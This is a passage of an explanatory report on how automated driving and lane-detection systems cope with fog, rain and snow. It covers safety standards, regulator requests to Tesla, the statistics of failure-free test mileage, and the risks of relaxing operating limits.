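At 30 km/h, a car braking fairly hard stops in about six metres, so even 20 metres of visibility leaves enough room. The BYD also gave no warning that its systems had stopped working properly. ADAC wants manufacturers to tell drivers clearly when an assistance system is unavailable. The test did not cover lane keeping, and a car that brakes well in fog may still fail to detect the lane lines.

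Waymo combines several of these protections in its driverless cars. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, with heating and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear. Software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and the car slows down, and accelerates and brakes more gently, when it detects less grip. To validate the system for snow, Waymo drives on public roads in places such as Denver and Detroit, tests loss of traction on closed courses, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. It also sets rules for the local conditions in which the cars may operate.

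Waymo's October 2025 account contains no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system performs in snow. Rain can still cause trouble. *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?* (Gordon, 2026) mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car confused by a downpour. The company's measures against rain include live weather maps that can direct cars away from flooded roads, which is sometimes the safest option no matter how much training data the system has.

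### What standards and regulators ask about

Safety rules concern the whole driving system and the conditions in which it may operate. These conditions, called its operational design domain, are the roads, weather, light and speeds it is designed for.

ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that arise even though no part has broken. One example is a lane detector that works as built but follows a tyre track in snow. Under the standard, developers are expected to identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk, and look for dangerous situations they had not anticipated. A test that covers only known kinds of generated fog does little to reveal those unanticipated situations.

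ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must specify what their training and test data must contain, check that the data meet those requirements, and explain why the remaining errors are acceptable. For generated images, this would include recording the generator, the source photographs, the label checks and the rejected images.

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop watching the road. The system must detect weather that shortens its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over before the car starts stopping itself. Baresi and colleagues interpret this regulation and ISO 21448 as requiring tests across a wide range of operating conditions. None of UN Regulation 157, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800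 sets a minimum F1 for lane detection.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla show what a regulator may want to know about the data after crashes. The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test sets for Tesla's visibility monitoring. It also asks for the numbers of correct and false detections, the thresholds, and ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the system.

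The request does not cover which of those examples are generated. A developer should report generated and real images separately, along with the number of source photographs and separate drives, because many generated images can share one source photograph.

### How much driving is enough

A record without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails on a share p of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

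(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n trips fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three" because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 foggy trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one trip fails and about 6.3/n if two fail.

The approximation is too high for very small samples. In the US winter tests, the camera-based car kept its lane on ice in all seven runs, but even by the exact formula, its true failure rate could have been as high as 35%.

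Showing that crashes are rare requires driving very long distances. If a company drove 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, the true crash rate could still be one every 17,000 miles. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles in rain, showing that an automated system is no worse would take 300 million rainy miles without a fatal crash. In principle, the count starts again whenever the company retrains the detector, because the new version may fail in new ways.

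Simulation can provide many more trips, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulator. A million simulated trips without a failure would show that the system almost never fails in that generated snow, but not how often it fails in real snow. Trips that use the same generator and roads are also not independent.

Comparing two versions of a system is more practical with events that happen more often than crashes, such as unintended lane crossings. Suppose a new detector halves the rate of crossings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need to drive enough to produce about 46 crossings with the old version and 23 with the new one. If the old version crosses a line once every 500 wet miles, each version has to drive about 23,000 wet miles.

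Such a test should use similar roads, speeds and weather for both versions of the detector, and count how often drivers intervene. Otherwise, a more cautious driver could make the detector look better. Fewer lane crossings also do not guarantee fewer crashes, because the ones that disappear may be the least dangerous. Recording the size of each crossing, the traffic nearby and the time since any warning would help show whether the dangerous crossings have also become less frequent.

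### Using the system in worse weather

A manufacturer could use a better fog score to justify letting its system drive in thicker fog. Suppose the system fails on 2% of foggy trips, and training on generated fog halves that rate. Over 1,000 foggy trips, failures fall from 20 to 10. If the manufacturer then relaxes the limits and the number of foggy trips triples, a 1% failure rate produces 30 failures. This is worse than keeping the old limits if people driving themselves would have failed on fewer than 1% of the 2,000 extra trips.

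Companies already have commercial reasons to claim that their systems work in a wide range of conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" implies more capability than the system has. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that a guide to Tesla's robotaxi lists moderate rain, fog and snow among its operating conditions. Neither source connects these claims to generated training images, but better scores on such images could make similar claims easier to defend.

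The main reply is that detectors already encounter bad weather. Many driver-assistance systems stay available in rain, and fog can form during a trip. Cars would still drive in these conditions even if their detectors were not trained for them.

Even a system with strict weather limits needs a detector that works somewhat beyond them. At 60 mph, a car travels about 270 metres during a 10-second handover, and fog may thicken in that time. The detector has to keep finding the lane until the driver takes control, which is a good reason to train it on worse weather than the system is allowed to start in.

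Better lane detection is weaker evidence of safer driving if it makes drivers less attentive. Digital Trends describes this as automation complacency, in which people find it harder to stay alert the more smoothly a system handles routine driving. A detector that fails half as often could therefore leave the driver slower to respond when it does fail. Researchers would need tests with real drivers to measure this effect, because F1 scores and simulations without a driver don't measure how drivers respond.

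The operating limits should therefore come from tests of the complete system, including its warnings and handovers, in real weather. They should also be quantities that can be measured while driving, such as a minimum visibility in metres or a maximum speed on snow. "Moderate fog" is too vague, as are FoggyCULane's density settings. If the system cannot detect when it has reached a limit, the limit must be strict enough for someone else to enforce, for example by keeping a robotaxi fleet off the road when fog is forecast.
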